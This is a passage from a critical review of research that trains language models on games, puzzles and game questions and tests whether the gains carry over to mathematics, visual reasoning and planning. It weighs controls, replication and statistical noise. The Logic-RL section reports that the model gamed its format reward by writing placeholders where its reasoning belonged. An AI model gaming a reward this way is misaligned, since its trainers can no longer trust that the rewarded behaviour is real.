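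Liu and colleagues then ran a test similar to the delayed test used in research on chess lessons. They gave the game-trained model the mathematics training as well, and it scored 46.5, compared with 46.0 for a model with mathematics training alone. The lead from game training had shrunk from 10.5 points to 0.5. This suggests that mathematics training would have supplied most of what the model gained from games.

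When games came after mathematics instead, the average rose from 46.0 to 48.1 (the paper prints 47.9, but the rows average 48.1). The games may have caused this gain, but so could the longer training, since no copy received more mathematics training in place of the games. There was also no copy trained with rewards for correct format alone or with random rewards, which other researchers have found to raise some Qwen models' mathematics scores.

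### Unfamiliar games

Liu and colleagues found strong near transfer when they tested the model on harder variants of its training games, again with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as the opponent.

| Game | Untrained model | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board | 5.5 | 17.8 | 27.3 |
| Kuhn poker with five cards | 21.9 | 28.6 | 50.1 |
| Negotiation over eight resources | 5.5 | 8.7 | 31.0 |

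On the original games, the model trained by imitation won 39.1 per cent on average and the model trained by self-play won 47.1 per cent. On the variants, their win rates fell to 18.4 and 36.1 per cent respectively, though the self-play model had almost no difficulty with five-card poker. The imitation model seems to have learned much of its play as responses to familiar positions.

The model trained on all three games also improved at games with different rules. Its win rate rose from 16.7 to 51.4 per cent at Liar's Dice, from 20.5 to 39.3 at Connect Four, and from 20.6 to 37.2 at Snake. Some of this gain must again come from learning to make legal moves, which the untrained model often failed to do.

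Liu and colleagues also argue that each training game prepares a model for games that require similar thinking. To test this, they had models trained on a single game play one another. The tic-tac-toe model won 56.0 per cent of its games at Snake, which they class as spatial. At Pig Dice, in which a player decides whether to keep rolling a die or bank the points, the poker model won 91.7 per cent and the negotiation model won 1.1 per cent. Because the game involves so much luck, the 1.1 per cent seems more likely to come from a model breaking the rules or never banking its points than from weak probabilistic reasoning.

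Another table in the paper contradicts the pattern, with three cases in which the supposedly matching specialist did worse than another. Against Gemini, the poker model was better at Connect Four than the tic-tac-toe model (39.1 against 30.8 per cent), although Connect Four is much like tic-tac-toe on a larger board. The negotiation model was better at Snake than the tic-tac-toe model, and the tic-tac-toe model was better at Liar's Dice than the poker model. Game training seems to have helped with unfamiliar games in general, but there is little sign that the benefit depended on a match in spatial, probabilistic or strategic skill.

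Of the unfamiliar games, Truth and Deception most resembles strategy among people. One player knows which of several statements is true and tries to mislead the other, who asks questions before choosing one. Each specialist model played against the other two. The negotiation model won 55.8 per cent of its games, the tic-tac-toe model 48.7 per cent and the poker model 45.4 per cent. One would predict this order, but the differences are small. The comparison also lacks an untrained model, so it can't show whether self-play made the models better at deceiving or at detecting deception.

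### Counting patterns of reasoning

If training on games improves a model's mathematics by teaching it useful reasoning steps, those steps should appear more often in its mathematical work. Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to find recurring patterns in 290 poker games and 46,792 attempted solutions to mathematics problems from three stages of training. They then used it to label each text with the patterns it contained.

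Three reasoning patterns appeared in both the games and the mathematical solutions. Case analysis (listing the possibilities and treating each in turn) occurred in 72 per cent of games and 71 per cent of mathematical solutions late in training. Expected-value calculation, which weighs each outcome by its probability, rose from 15 to 78 per cent in games and from 12 to 28 per cent in mathematics. Recognizing regularities reached 35 per cent in games and 45 per cent in mathematics.

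The model uses case analysis in both poker and mathematics. When it holds a Jack, it compares the cost of calling with that of folding. To solve an equation containing $3^n$, it tries $n = 0, 1, 2$ and $3$ and then rules out larger values. Training on poker plausibly made the model more likely to use case analysis in mathematics.

The percentages are weaker evidence than the example. Liu and colleagues describe the step from 72 to 71 per cent as near-perfect transfer, but it compares two kinds of text at the same stage of training, rather than mathematical solutions before and after the games. The rise from 12 to 28 per cent in expected-value calculation does compare solutions before and after, but few problems in algebra or geometry need that method. It would also help to know how often the model trained against a fixed opponent used case analysis, since that model didn't improve at mathematics.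 If it did so just as often as the self-play model, case analysis would not explain the gain.

GPT-4.1's instructions may also have encouraged it to find transfer. In one prompt, Liu and colleagues described patterns found in both domains as evidence of transfer and asked GPT-4.1 to explain why certain patterns transfer well. They spot-checked its labels by hand. In one of their published examples, the model, late in training, answered a three-part astronomy question under the headings "Case 1", "Case 2" and "Case 3", which they present as systematic case analysis. But the three parts were separate questions, so the headings are better evidence of how the model formats its answers than of how it reasons.

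### A reward for abstract reasoning

A win reinforces a remark that a King usually wins as much as an expected-value calculation. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, tried to separate the two. They kept SPIRAL's three games, its base model and its 400 updates, and had GPT-4 read the reasoning and alter the advantage:

$$A_{\text{mod}}(\tau) = A_{\text{game}}(\tau)\,\varphi(\tau) + \beta\,\psi(\tau), \qquad \beta = 0.2.$$

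The first score, $\varphi$, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the reasoning would apply outside the game. It combines marks for abstract concepts (35 per cent), a reusable structure such as a list of cases (35 per cent) and appeal to general principles (30 per cent). The second score, $\psi$, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens from turn to turn, adapts to the opponent and builds on earlier conclusions. GPT-4 scored only a sample of the games, which cost about $100 per run, and the rest received the sample's average.

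The win in the earlier example had an advantage of 0.665. If its reasoning gets full marks for concepts and structure and half marks for principles, $\varphi$ is 0.85. If the reasoning deepens and stays coherent but doesn't adapt, $\psi$ is 0.75. The modified advantage is then 0.665 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.75, or about 0.72. If the model wins purely by rule of thumb and both scores are 0, the modified advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the win.

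Abstract reasoning that ends in a loss gets an advantage of −1.235 × 0.85 + 0.15, or about −0.90, so training strongly discourages it but doesn't discourage a rule of thumb that loses. The coefficient $\varphi$ therefore makes the model learn mainly from the games in which it reasoned abstractly, and abstraction becomes more common only if it tends to win. Only $\psi$ directly rewards the manner of reasoning.

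The model's reasoning in games became more abstract after training. Five annotators, who didn't know which model had written what, rated 50 pieces of game reasoning from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. The untrained model averaged 2.48 for abstraction, the SPIRAL model 3.24 and the Stratagem model 4.06. SPIRAL's score gives some support to Liu and colleagues, because it suggests that training on wins and losses alone can make reasoning more general. However, the score covers only poker and tic-tac-toe, and the annotators read no mathematical reasoning.

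Feng and colleagues' scores on the same eight tests average 33.1 for the untrained model, 37.5 for SPIRAL, 40.8 for Stratagem without $\psi$ and 43.3 for the full method. On a test of writing short programs, SPIRAL and Stratagem scored almost the same, at 77.4 and 77.9 per cent, compared with 67.9 per cent for the untrained model.

The 43.3 is probably somewhat high, because Feng and colleagues compared five values of $\beta$ on these same tests. The other four averaged between 38.9 and 41.7, so part of the chosen value's lead may be luck. They also applied both methods to an instruction-trained model. Stratagem scored higher than SPIRAL on all five tests reported, but they give no scores for that model before game training.

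### The rerun of SPIRAL

Feng and colleagues ran SPIRAL's official code for their comparison, which makes their experiment a partial replication by another group. The table compares their results with those in the earlier and current versions of Liu and colleagues' paper. All figures are for Qwen3-4B-Base trained on three games.

| Test | Untrained, earlier version | Trained, earlier version | Untrained, current version | Trained, current version | Trained, rerun |
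|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 65.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | 78.2 | 71.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 9.6 | 19.7 | 10.0 |
| AMC-23 | 50.0 | 55.0 | 42.4 | 61.6 | 45.0 |
| Minerva Math | 24.3 | 38.6 | 29.4 | 42.6 | 42.3 |
| Average of eight tests | 33.1 | 42.3 | 34.0 | 44.5 | 37.5 |

In the rerun, game training still raised the average, but by 4.4 points instead of 9.2 or 10.5. The game-trained model scored 45 per cent on AMC-23, below the 50 per cent reported for the untrained model. Liu and colleagues' current version reports a rise from 42.4 to 61.6 on the same test.

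Differences in measurement explain part of this. In the current version of their paper, Liu and colleagues average 32 attempts at each AIME and AMC problem. Feng and colleagues' scores on these tests all correspond to whole numbers of problems, as single attempts would produce. The untrained model is the same in both versions of Liu and colleagues' paper, but its scores on MATH500 and AMC-23 each differ by 7.6 points between versions. A change in testing can evidently shift a score by more than the 4.8 points that the current version reports game training adds on MATH500.

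Feng and colleagues' scores for the untrained model match those in the earlier version of Liu and colleagues' paper on all eight tests, to the decimal. Liu and colleagues obtained two of those scores with worked examples, but Feng and colleagues say that none of their own tests used any. The most likely explanation is that Feng and colleagues copied the scores. If so, the apparent fall from 50 to 45 on AMC-23 is between scores from two different test set-ups, so it is poor evidence that game training did harm.

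Feng and colleagues also had less reason to optimize SPIRAL than their own method, as is usual when researchers run a competitor's code. A better replication would train several copies from each starting point and test the trained and untrained models together.

### What three problems are worth

Feng and colleagues report that Stratagem raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 10 to 20 per cent. The test has 30 problems, so the model solved six instead of three. On AMC-23, which has 40 problems, the score fell from 50 to 45 per cent, a difference of two problems.

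With one attempt at each problem, a score of 10 per cent on 30 problems has a standard error of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{30}} \approx 0.055,$$

or 5.5 percentage points, and the error on the difference between two such scores is larger still. Suppose, to be generous, that the three extra problems were the only ones on which the two models differed. If each difference were as likely to favour one model as the other, all three would favour the same model one time in four.

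Feng and colleagues' trials with $\beta$ illustrate the problem. As $\beta$ rose from 0.01 to 0.30, the AIME 2024 score fell from 16.7 to 10.0, then rose to 13.3, 20.0 and 23.3. The highest score came from the setting with the worst overall average.

Averaging 32 attempts reduces the random variation from sampling answers to about one point on AIME, but scores also vary between training runs. In Liu and colleagues' three repeats, the AIME 2024 score was 18.8 with a spread of 2.5. The rise from 9.6 is well outside that range, so variation between runs doesn't explain the main result for Qwen3-4B-Base. Gains of one or two points on models that could already follow instructions are much less certain, especially where the model was trained only once.

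### A cooperative game and a model that already reasons

In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, which had already learned to reason step by step, on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players give hints and see one another's cards but not their own. They call the model trained on all three games the generalist.

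Their method also compares each player only with others in the same role, but it scores each turn separately, adding up the rewards from that point to the end of the game and subtracting the average for that role. This matters most in Hanabi, where every card played successfully earns a point at once, whereas in tic-tac-toe the result comes only at the end.

The reward also depends on the form of the reply. A player who makes an invalid move loses 10 points and the game ends, while the most a player can win in any game is 4 points. Shorter replies earn a bonus of up to 0.5 points, which falls to zero at 2,048 tokens. Learning to give valid, concise answers could therefore raise a model's scores elsewhere even if its strategy did not improve.

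Skill carried over between games. Yuan and colleagues report that the generalist improved by 28.7 per cent at Leduc Hold'em, a larger poker game, and by 22.9 per cent at a harder version of Hanabi, with 1,000 games per test. A model trained only on tic-tac-toe also improved at the small version of Hanabi.

On seven reasoning tests, the untrained model averaged 60.74, the generalist answering alone averaged 62.79, and a SPIRAL-trained version averaged 63.75. The generalist did worse than the untrained model on AIME, by one problem, and on GPQA, where the score fell from 39.4 to 34.9. Most of its average gain came from AQUA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, where the score rose from 39.8 to 52.0. Without AQUA, the average gain is 0.36 points instead of 2.05.

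The AQUA score is suspicious for another reason. Before game training, the model answered 39.8 per cent of these questions correctly on its own, but 80.7 per cent in MAD, a system in which copies of a model debate the answer. Debate hardly changed its scores on two other sets of mathematics problems. It is unlikely to double a model's ability at simple algebra without improving its other mathematics. More probably, the model on its own often failed to give its answer in a form that the test accepted, and game training partly corrected this.

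Yuan and colleagues base their main claim on such multi-agent systems, and report gains of up to 10.0 points on AIME (again three problems) and 3.5 on average. In the debate system, the untrained model averaged 72.45, the SPIRAL-trained version 73.41 and the copy trained only on tic-tac-toe 75.01. One can reasonably expect more transfer here than on a test the model takes alone, because a debater, like a player, has to respond to what someone else has just done. But the model still receives a question with one correct answer, and the other debaters' aims are fixed in advance.

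## Experiments with arcade games, visual games and puzzles

Liu and colleagues credited the gains from self-play to an opponent that keeps improving, but other researchers report gains without one. These researchers train models on arcade games, questions about games or logic puzzles, and the model receives a score as soon as it answers.

### Snake, one move at a time

In *Play to Generalize*, researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Snake and a game about rotated objects, using a method they named Visual Game Learning (ViGaL). Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a vision-language model, meaning it accepts images as well as text, and has about seven billion parameters.

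In this version of Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a ten-by-ten board. A snake dies if it runs into the edge, itself or the other snake. The model receives a picture of the board and text giving the rules and the coordinates of every snake and apple. It writes out its reasoning, then names the best next move and any moves that would immediately kill its snake. A correct answer earns 1 point, and correct formatting earns another 0.1.

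Suppose the snake's head is at (4, 4) and there are apples at (7, 5) and (1, 1). The Manhattan distance, which counts steps along the grid, is 3 + 1 = 4 to the apple at (7, 5) and 3 + 3 = 6 to the one at (1, 1). The snake should therefore go right or up, toward the nearer apple. If the other snake occupies (5, 4), going right is fatal, so "up" is the best move and "right" is the worst.

The language model trains on 36,000 separate Snake positions instead of playing the game. The positions come from games in which a small separate network played both snakes. The model answers one position, receives its reward and goes on to another, which doesn't depend on the move it chose. The researchers define the best move as one that brings the snake closer to the nearest apple without killing it immediately. Finding that move takes some arithmetic and a check of the neighbouring squares, but hardly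 any looking ahead.

The other game, Rotation, is closer to a puzzle. The model sees two pictures of a 3D object and decides whether the rotation between them is 90 or 180 degrees. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. On unfamiliar objects, the starting model scored 47.4 per cent and the trained model scored 71.9 per cent.

The trained model also won nine of ten full matches of Snake against its starting model. It won six of ten against OpenAI's o4-mini, but ten matches are too few to show which model plays better.

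### Scores on mathematics, spatial tests and Atari

The table gives average scores in per cent. The last column is for MM-Eureka, a copy of the same starting model that other researchers trained on mathematics problems.

| Tests | Starting model | After Snake | After Rotation | After both | MM-Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with images (three tests) | 47.7 | 49.4 | 49.3 | 50.6 | 50.1 |
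| Geometry (two tests) | 44.8 | 55.0 | 57.9 | 57.1 | 28.4 |
| Arithmetic about 3D scenes (two tests) | 54.9 | 82.6 | 80.7 | 81.7 | 79.3 |
| University subjects (two tests) | 45.7 | 46.2 | 45.9 | 47.7 | 46.4 |

Training on both games raised the score on MathVista, a set of math questions about images, from 68.0 to 71.9. The score on MMMU, which covers university subjects, rose from 54.3 to 58.0, but the score on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, rose only from 37.0 to 37.4.

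The largest gain, on arithmetic about 3D scenes, isn't specific to games. MM-Eureka, which was trained on reasoning problems, gained nearly as much, and two other models trained on such problems scored slightly higher than the game-trained model. The starting model probably had some simple difficulty with these tests that several kinds of training can remove.

The comparison with mathematics training is less favourable to games than it looks. The game-trained model leads MM-Eureka by only 0.5 points in mathematics. Its 28.7-point lead in geometry comes entirely from one test, Geometry3K, on which MM-Eureka scored 3.8 per cent and the starting model 45.6. Mathematics training is unlikely to make a model that much worse at geometry, and on the other geometry test MM-Eureka scored 53.1 to the game-trained model's 51.0. More probably, MM-Eureka gave its Geometry3K answers in a form that the test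 didn't accept. Roughly equalling MM-Eureka in mathematics is still a good result for a model trained on Snake and object rotation.

The researchers then gave the game-trained model the same mathematics training as MM-Eureka. Its scores on the three mathematics tests average 51.5 (the paper prints 51.8), 1.4 points above MM-Eureka. Liu and colleagues found a lead of 0.5 points in a similar experiment. In both experiments, the game-trained model had also trained for longer.

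Game training made the model slightly worse at some tasks. Its score fell from 95.7 to 92.7 on DocVQA, which has questions about scanned documents, and from 68.5 to 67.3 on RealWorldQA, which uses everyday photographs. Its average across all the general visual tests barely changed, from 72.4 to 72.2. MM-Eureka's average was 71.8, and some other reasoning models lost several points.

The researchers also tested the model on seven Atari games that it hadn't trained on, and near transfer was uneven. Its total score rose from 1,253 to 2,251, but the games award points on very different scales, and Ms. Pac-Man (670 to 1,370) and Space Invaders (85 to 280) accounted for about 90 per cent of the increase. The model improved slightly at Seaquest, Alien and Frogger. It didn't improve at the two paddle games, where its score stayed at −26 in Pong and fell from 9 to 0 in Breakout.

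### How much the instructions contribute

Besides the rules, the prompts contain instructions, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, on how to solve each game. For Snake, the instructions are to calculate Manhattan distances, predict the other snake's next move and check every option. Each Rotation prompt includes one of five methods, such as measuring angles from the centre or converting points to polar coordinates.

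The researchers claim that the model improved "without seeing any worked solutions, equations, or diagrams". This is hard to accept for Rotation, because one method in the prompt applies a rotation matrix to a pair of coordinates and others work through examples with angles. Some of the examples are also wrong. The matrix moves the point (3, 1) to (1, −3), not to (−1, 3), the answer given in the prompt. Another example describes a rotation that reverses the order of a triangle's corners, which only a reflection can do. The model therefore probably didn't learn correct geometry from the examples, but it could have learned to set up coordinates and measure angles.

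To see how much the instructions mattered, the researchers trained more copies of the model without them. They also trained a copy on Snake with the full prompts but with random moves marked as correct, and another by supervised fine-tuning.

| Training | Mathematics | 3D scenes | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 54.9 | 44.8 |
| Snake, full method | 49.4 | 82.6 | 55.0 |
| Snake, no reasoning instructions | 48.0 | 80.4 | 50.1 |
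| Snake, random moves marked as correct | 47.5 | 55.4 | 47.5 |
| Snake, supervised fine-tuning | 38.0 | 71.5 | 32.1 |
| Rotation, full method | 49.3 | 80.7 | 57.9 |
| Rotation, no reasoning instructions | 48.9 | 80.4 | 54.8 |

Without the instructions to reason in a particular way, training on Snake raised the mathematics score by 0.3 points instead of 1.7. About four-fifths of the gain in mathematics, and half of the gain in geometry, depended on these instructions. Without them, training on Rotation still produced three-quarters of its gain in mathematics.

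These differences are small, and each seems to come from one training run. Other changes to the Snake method, such as asking only for the best move or leaving out the picture, also lowered the mathematics score by 0.5 to 1.2 points. The same pattern would appear if the researchers had adjusted their method until it did well on these tests.

The copy trained with random rewards is the more convincing control. It read the same instructions, saw the same boards and earned the same reward for correct formatting, but it hardly improved except for a gain of 2.7 points in geometry. The instructions helped only when the model was also rewarded for choosing good moves. The gain on 3D scenes, which random rewards didn't produce, must also have required rewards for good moves.

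Training on Snake helped more with math questions about coordinates and algebraic expressions, while training on Rotation helped more with questions about angles and lengths. The researchers attribute this difference to the games, but the prompts could explain it equally well, because the Snake prompt contains many coordinates and the Rotation prompt contains many angles.

With enough attempts per problem, the starting model solved more problems than the game-trained one, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. On this measure, game training made the model more likely to answer correctly on the first attempt but didn't increase the number of problems it could solve given many attempts.

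### Answering questions about games

In *Game-RL*, Tong, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained vision-language models on questions about games. Their method, Code2Logic, turns a game's code into questions whose answers a program can compute. For Sokoban, a game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets, a language model first writes the game's code. The researchers then design, with a language model's help, a template for questions such as where the player will be after moving left, up, down and down. Finally, a program creates a random board and a random series of moves, runs them through the game's code and stores the player's final position as the answer.

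GameQA is a set of about 140,000 questions on 30 games. Some questions are about what is on the screen, and others are about what will happen after a series of moves or which strategy is best. Each needs only one reply, either a multiple-choice option or a short answer such as a number. During training, a separate language model compared the reply with the stored answer and gave a reward of 1 or 0. Because that model can accept unusual wording, learning the expected format should matter less than in studies that require an exact text match.

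Tong and colleagues trained four models on 5,000 questions from 20 of the games and kept the other ten for testing. The general tests cover mathematics, charts, university subjects and everyday images.

| Model | Familiar games, before and after | New games, before and after | Seven general tests, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 22.2 → 29.4 | 20.1 → 23.9 | 45.9 → 47.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.5 → 33.1 | 27.6 → 28.8 | 54.5 → 55.9 |
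| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.8 → 32.1 | 27.1 → 30.5 | 49.9 → 52.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 21.8 → 33.5 | 20.4 → 23.3 | 41.2 → 42.3 |

All four models improved on average at everything they were tested on, but they remained poor at the games. Undergraduates who didn't know the new games answered 81.6 per cent of a sample of the questions correctly.

The researchers also trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three sets of mathematical questions about images. The best set, MultiMath, raised the average over the seven general tests by 2.9 points with 8,000 questions, compared with 2.4 points for 5,000 game questions. On the three mathematics tests alone, the game questions did as well as MultiMath, averaging 50.6 against 50.4. A mixture of game questions and MultiMath raised the overall average by 3.3 points but left the mathematics average at 50.6, so any benefit from mixing was outside mathematics.

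Tong and colleagues also found that a model's skill at its training games poorly predicted its performance elsewhere. Supervised fine-tuning on 40,000 worked answers raised the models' scores on familiar games by 22 to 25 points, about two to four times as much as reinforcement learning did, but lowered their average on the general tests by between 0.8 and 5.4 points. The amount of training differed as well as the method, so supervised fine-tuning may not be the only cause of the drop. In *Play to Generalize*, supervised fine-tuning on Snake data also lowered mathematics scores, although it had raised them in Liu and colleagues' experiments on text games.

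Repeating questions also affected near and far transfer differently. With the same number of training steps, a smaller model improved most at new games after ten passes through 500 questions (2.5 points, compared with 1.8 after one pass through 5,000). On the general tests, the single pass through 5,000 questions worked best.

The conference version of *Game-RL* (Tong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) claims that adding games consistently improves general reasoning. In the earlier version, the smaller model did best after training on 20 games, but its gain on the general tests was slightly larger with four games (0.66 points) than with ten (0.63). These results are stronger evidence that training on 20 games helps than that gains rise steadily with the number of games.

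### A spy game with images

*Vision-Zero* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied self-play to images with a version of the party game Who Is the Spy, in which one model plays all five players. Four of them, the civilians, see the same picture, while the fifth, the spy, sees a blank one. Over two rounds, everyone gives a clue about the picture, and the spy has to invent plausible clues from what the others have said. The civilians then vote on who the spy is.

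The clues and the votes earn different rewards. If the spy receives $v_s$ votes, civilian $j$ receives $v_j$ votes and the average civilian receives $\bar v$, the rewards for clues are

$$r_s = -0.1\,(v_s - \bar v), \qquad r_j = \tfrac{0.1}{4}\,(v_s - \bar v) - 0.1\,(v_j - \bar v).$$

Suppose three civilians vote for the spy and one votes for another civilian, so $\bar v$ is 0.25. The spy gets −0.275, the three civilians who received no votes get about 0.094 each, and the civilian who received one gets about −0.006. That civilian loses reward despite being on the winning side, because its clue looked suspicious. The rewards add up to zero.

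Votes on who the spy is can be checked against the correct answer. A correct vote scores 1, a wrong vote scores −1 and admitting uncertainty scores −0.5. Training alternates between giving clues and voting, switching to clues when the spy has become too easy to identify and back to voting when the spy has become too hard to identify.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on computer-generated scenes, charts or photographs. Its average score on six mathematics and logic tests rose from 41.1 to between 44.3 and 44.5, so the type of picture made almost no difference. They also compared the spy game with reinforcement learning on MM-Eureka's mathematics problems, using two other models and the same settings.

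| Model | Before training | After mathematics problems | After the spy game |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 34.7 | 35.2 | 36.5 |
| InternVL3-14B | 45.8 | 45.4 | 47.4 |

This is a fairer comparison with mathematics training than the one in *Play to Generalize*, which used another group's model. But mathematics training hardly helped here, so it was a weak baseline for the spy game.

Self-play seems to have added little. On LogicVista, a test of logic with images, alternating between training on clues and training on votes scored 2 points higher than training on clues alone and 1 point higher than training on votes alone. Answering a single question about who the spy was helped the model slightly more than competing over clues, probably because rewards for clues depend on the votes, and poor voters can't tell a good clue from a bad one. Wang and colleagues give the same explanation.

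### Logic puzzles

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a text-only model on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In one puzzle, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave, but his statement would be true, and knaves cannot make true statements. Zoey must therefore be a knave and Oliver a knight. A program can generate any number of such puzzles, each with exactly one solution.

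Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven characters. A fully correct answer earned 2 points and a partly wrong one lost 1.5. Correct formatting earned 1 more point and incorrect formatting lost 1. They had to tighten the formatting rules repeatedly because the model found ways to collect the reward without reasoning, sometimes writing only a placeholder where its reasoning should have been.

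After training, the model solved 89 per cent of puzzles, up from 19 per cent. It solved 67 per cent of puzzles with eight characters, up from 1 per cent, although every puzzle in its training set had fewer characters. Its replies also grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000.

Xie and colleagues report that the model improved by 125 per cent on AIME problems from 2021 to 2024 and by 38 per cent on AMC problems, without any mathematics in the training. These are relative gains, so a rise from 4 to 9 per cent would count as a 125 per cent improvement, as would a rise from 40 to 90 per cent. AIME is very hard for a model of this size, so the 125 per cent gain probably represents a modest number of extra problems solved. The model had also learned to write four times as much before answering, which could help with long calculations even if its logic had not improved.

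*SynLogic* (2025) describes a broader collection, with 35 kinds of logic task at adjustable levels of difficulty. A model trained on it scored 6 points higher than a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. *SynLogic* also reports that adding logic tasks to mathematics and programming problems made training in those subjects more efficient. Mixing tasks can have this effect even if logic tasks alone do not improve mathematics, for instance because variety keeps a model from settling too early on one way of answering. Logic-RL provides more direct evidence that puzzles alone improve mathematics, though it used only one kind of puzzle and reported its gains in relative terms.

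Enigmata, a collection by Chen and colleagues (2025), has 36 families of puzzles, including Sudoku, Minesweeper and Countdown. According to the breakdown in *SAT-RL* (2026), Enigmata's test set has 1,901 questions, of which only 60 come from two-player games. Of these, 40 are on tic-tac-toe and 20 require finding a checkmate in one move. As in the rest of the collection, the model gives one reply and no opponent responds.

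A puzzle's reward can be wrong even when a program checks the answer. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Enigmata's checker for two families of puzzle accepted only one stored solution when others were valid, so a model that found a different correct solution would have received no credit. The paper also reports removing the crosswords, which contained made-up filler letters.

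### Planning and the size of the gain

In a full game, a player may have to revise a plan when the opponent does something unexpected, which a one-shot puzzle or a question about a game never requires. If planning were the skill that transfers, playing full games should bring the largest gains.

The labels don't match the amount of planning in these studies very well, though. The Snake model in *Play to Generalize* chooses single moves and needs almost no foresight. A Sokoban question in GameQA can require a model to follow the player through four moves, and a puzzle with eight knights and knaves requires it to try assumptions and withdraw them. Wang and colleagues' spy game involves real interaction, but only for two rounds.

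Three of the studies trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and tested it on MathVista, MathVerse and MathVision, so their gains can be roughly compared. The averages below come from each study's own scores before and after training.

| Study | What the model does in training | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, generated scenes | Gives clues, then votes | 47.5 | 51.3 | 3.7 |
| *Play to Generalize*, both games | Chooses one move or one angle | 47.7 | 50.6 | 2.9 |
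| Tong and colleagues, main results | Answers one question about a game | 47.6 | 49.7 | 2.2 |
| Tong and colleagues, comparison with mathematics data | Answers one question about a game | 47.6 | 50.6 | 3.0 |

The differences in gain are too small to rank the designs, although the most interactive one has the largest. Tong and colleagues' two results for the same method differ by 0.8 points, which is also the spy game's lead over Snake and Rotation. The studies also used different amounts of data and different prompts.

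Comparisons within one study suggest the opposite. Wang and colleagues found that training on votes alone worked better than training on clues alone. They also trained the model on Gobang, a board game in which players try to place five stones in a row. Gobang requires far more looking ahead than the spy game, but training on it didn't match the spy game's 3-point gain on MathVision. Logic-RL doesn't resolve the question, because it used a different model and reported relative gains.

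A direct test could train three copies of a model on Snake, with the same instructions and the same amount of text. One would play whole matches for a reward at the end, another would choose single moves as in *Play to Generalize*, and the third would answer questions about the board. The matches would need long snakes, because a long snake can trap itself by turning towards the nearest apple. *Play to Generalize* trained on positions with snakes of at most five squares, and its reward would have counted such a turn as the best move.

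## Tests of planning and multi-step agent tasks

A model answering a mathematics question writes one reply, with no feedback on its early steps. An agent has to choose an action, see what happened and revise its plan, perhaps dozens of times, so small error rates add up. If an agent gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a 20-step task only 36 per cent of the time. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can do much better. A mathematics score doesn't measure how reliably a model acts over many steps or how well it recovers from mistakes.

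### Stacking blocks and shopping online

In Blocksworld, a classic planning test, an agent rearranges stacked blocks. It moves one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top of it. Suppose block 1 is on block 3, which is on block 2, and the goal is to have block 3 on block 1 and block 1 on block 2. The agent first moves block 1 to the table. It could now put block 3 straight onto block 1, which would achieve half of the goal. But block 1 would then be covered and couldn't move onto block 2, so the agent would have to undo the move. The shortest solution puts block 3 on the table as well, then stacks block 1 on block 2 and block 3 on block 1. If a list gives the block underneath each of blocks 1, 2 and 3, with 0 for the table, the solution is

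$$[3,0,2] \to [0,0,2] \to [0,0,0] \to [2,0,0] \to [2,0,1].$$

WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent searches, opens product pages, chooses options such as size and colour, and tries to buy the item that matches a description.

*lmgame-Bench* (2025), which introduced a collection of video games for testing language models, also reports a training experiment that used both tests. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Sokoban with a single box on a six-by-six board, and another on Tetris with a four-by-four board, two block shapes and no rotation. Unlike the Snake model in *Play to Generalize*, these models played whole games and saw the new position after each reply. The table gives success rates in per cent.

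| Test | Untrained | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, six-by-six board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Sokoban, eight-by-eight board | 5.9 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| Tetris, one shape | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Tetris, two shapes | 4.7 | 5.1 | 14.5 |
| Blocksworld, described in English | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, as a list | 17.9 | 32.7 | 21.5 |
| Blocksworld, as a table of symbols | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
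| WebShop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD (writing database queries) | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

Scores rose on planning and web tasks, stayed the same on mathematics (GSM8K) and fell on database queries (BIRD), which is the reverse of the pattern in the self-play experiments. GSM8K scores had little room to improve, but that wasn't true of BIRD. The researchers also compared how eight leading models ranked on many tests and found that those good at Sokoban tended to be good at mathematics and coding, yet training on Sokoban improved neither. The correlation probably reflects each model's overall ability, and it doesn't show that practice at one task will help with the other.

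Sokoban training may have raised the Blocksworld scores by teaching the model to read symbolic descriptions rather than to plan better. All three versions of Blocksworld contain the same 156 problems, one for every pair of different arrangements of three blocks. The untrained model solved about 101 of them in English and 14 as tables, so it could already plan most of these moves and mainly had trouble with the notation. A Sokoban board is also a grid of symbols, so training on it could have helped with that notation, whereas better planning should have raised the score in English too. The problems are also short. None needs more than four moves, because two are always enough to put all three blocks on the table and two more are enough to build any arrangement.

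### Did the model learn only the answer format?

In the main experiment, the prompt required the model to write its reasoning in a marked section before giving its actions. To check whether training had only taught this format, the researchers also tested models with prompts that required only actions, and trained another copy on Sokoban with this kind of prompt.

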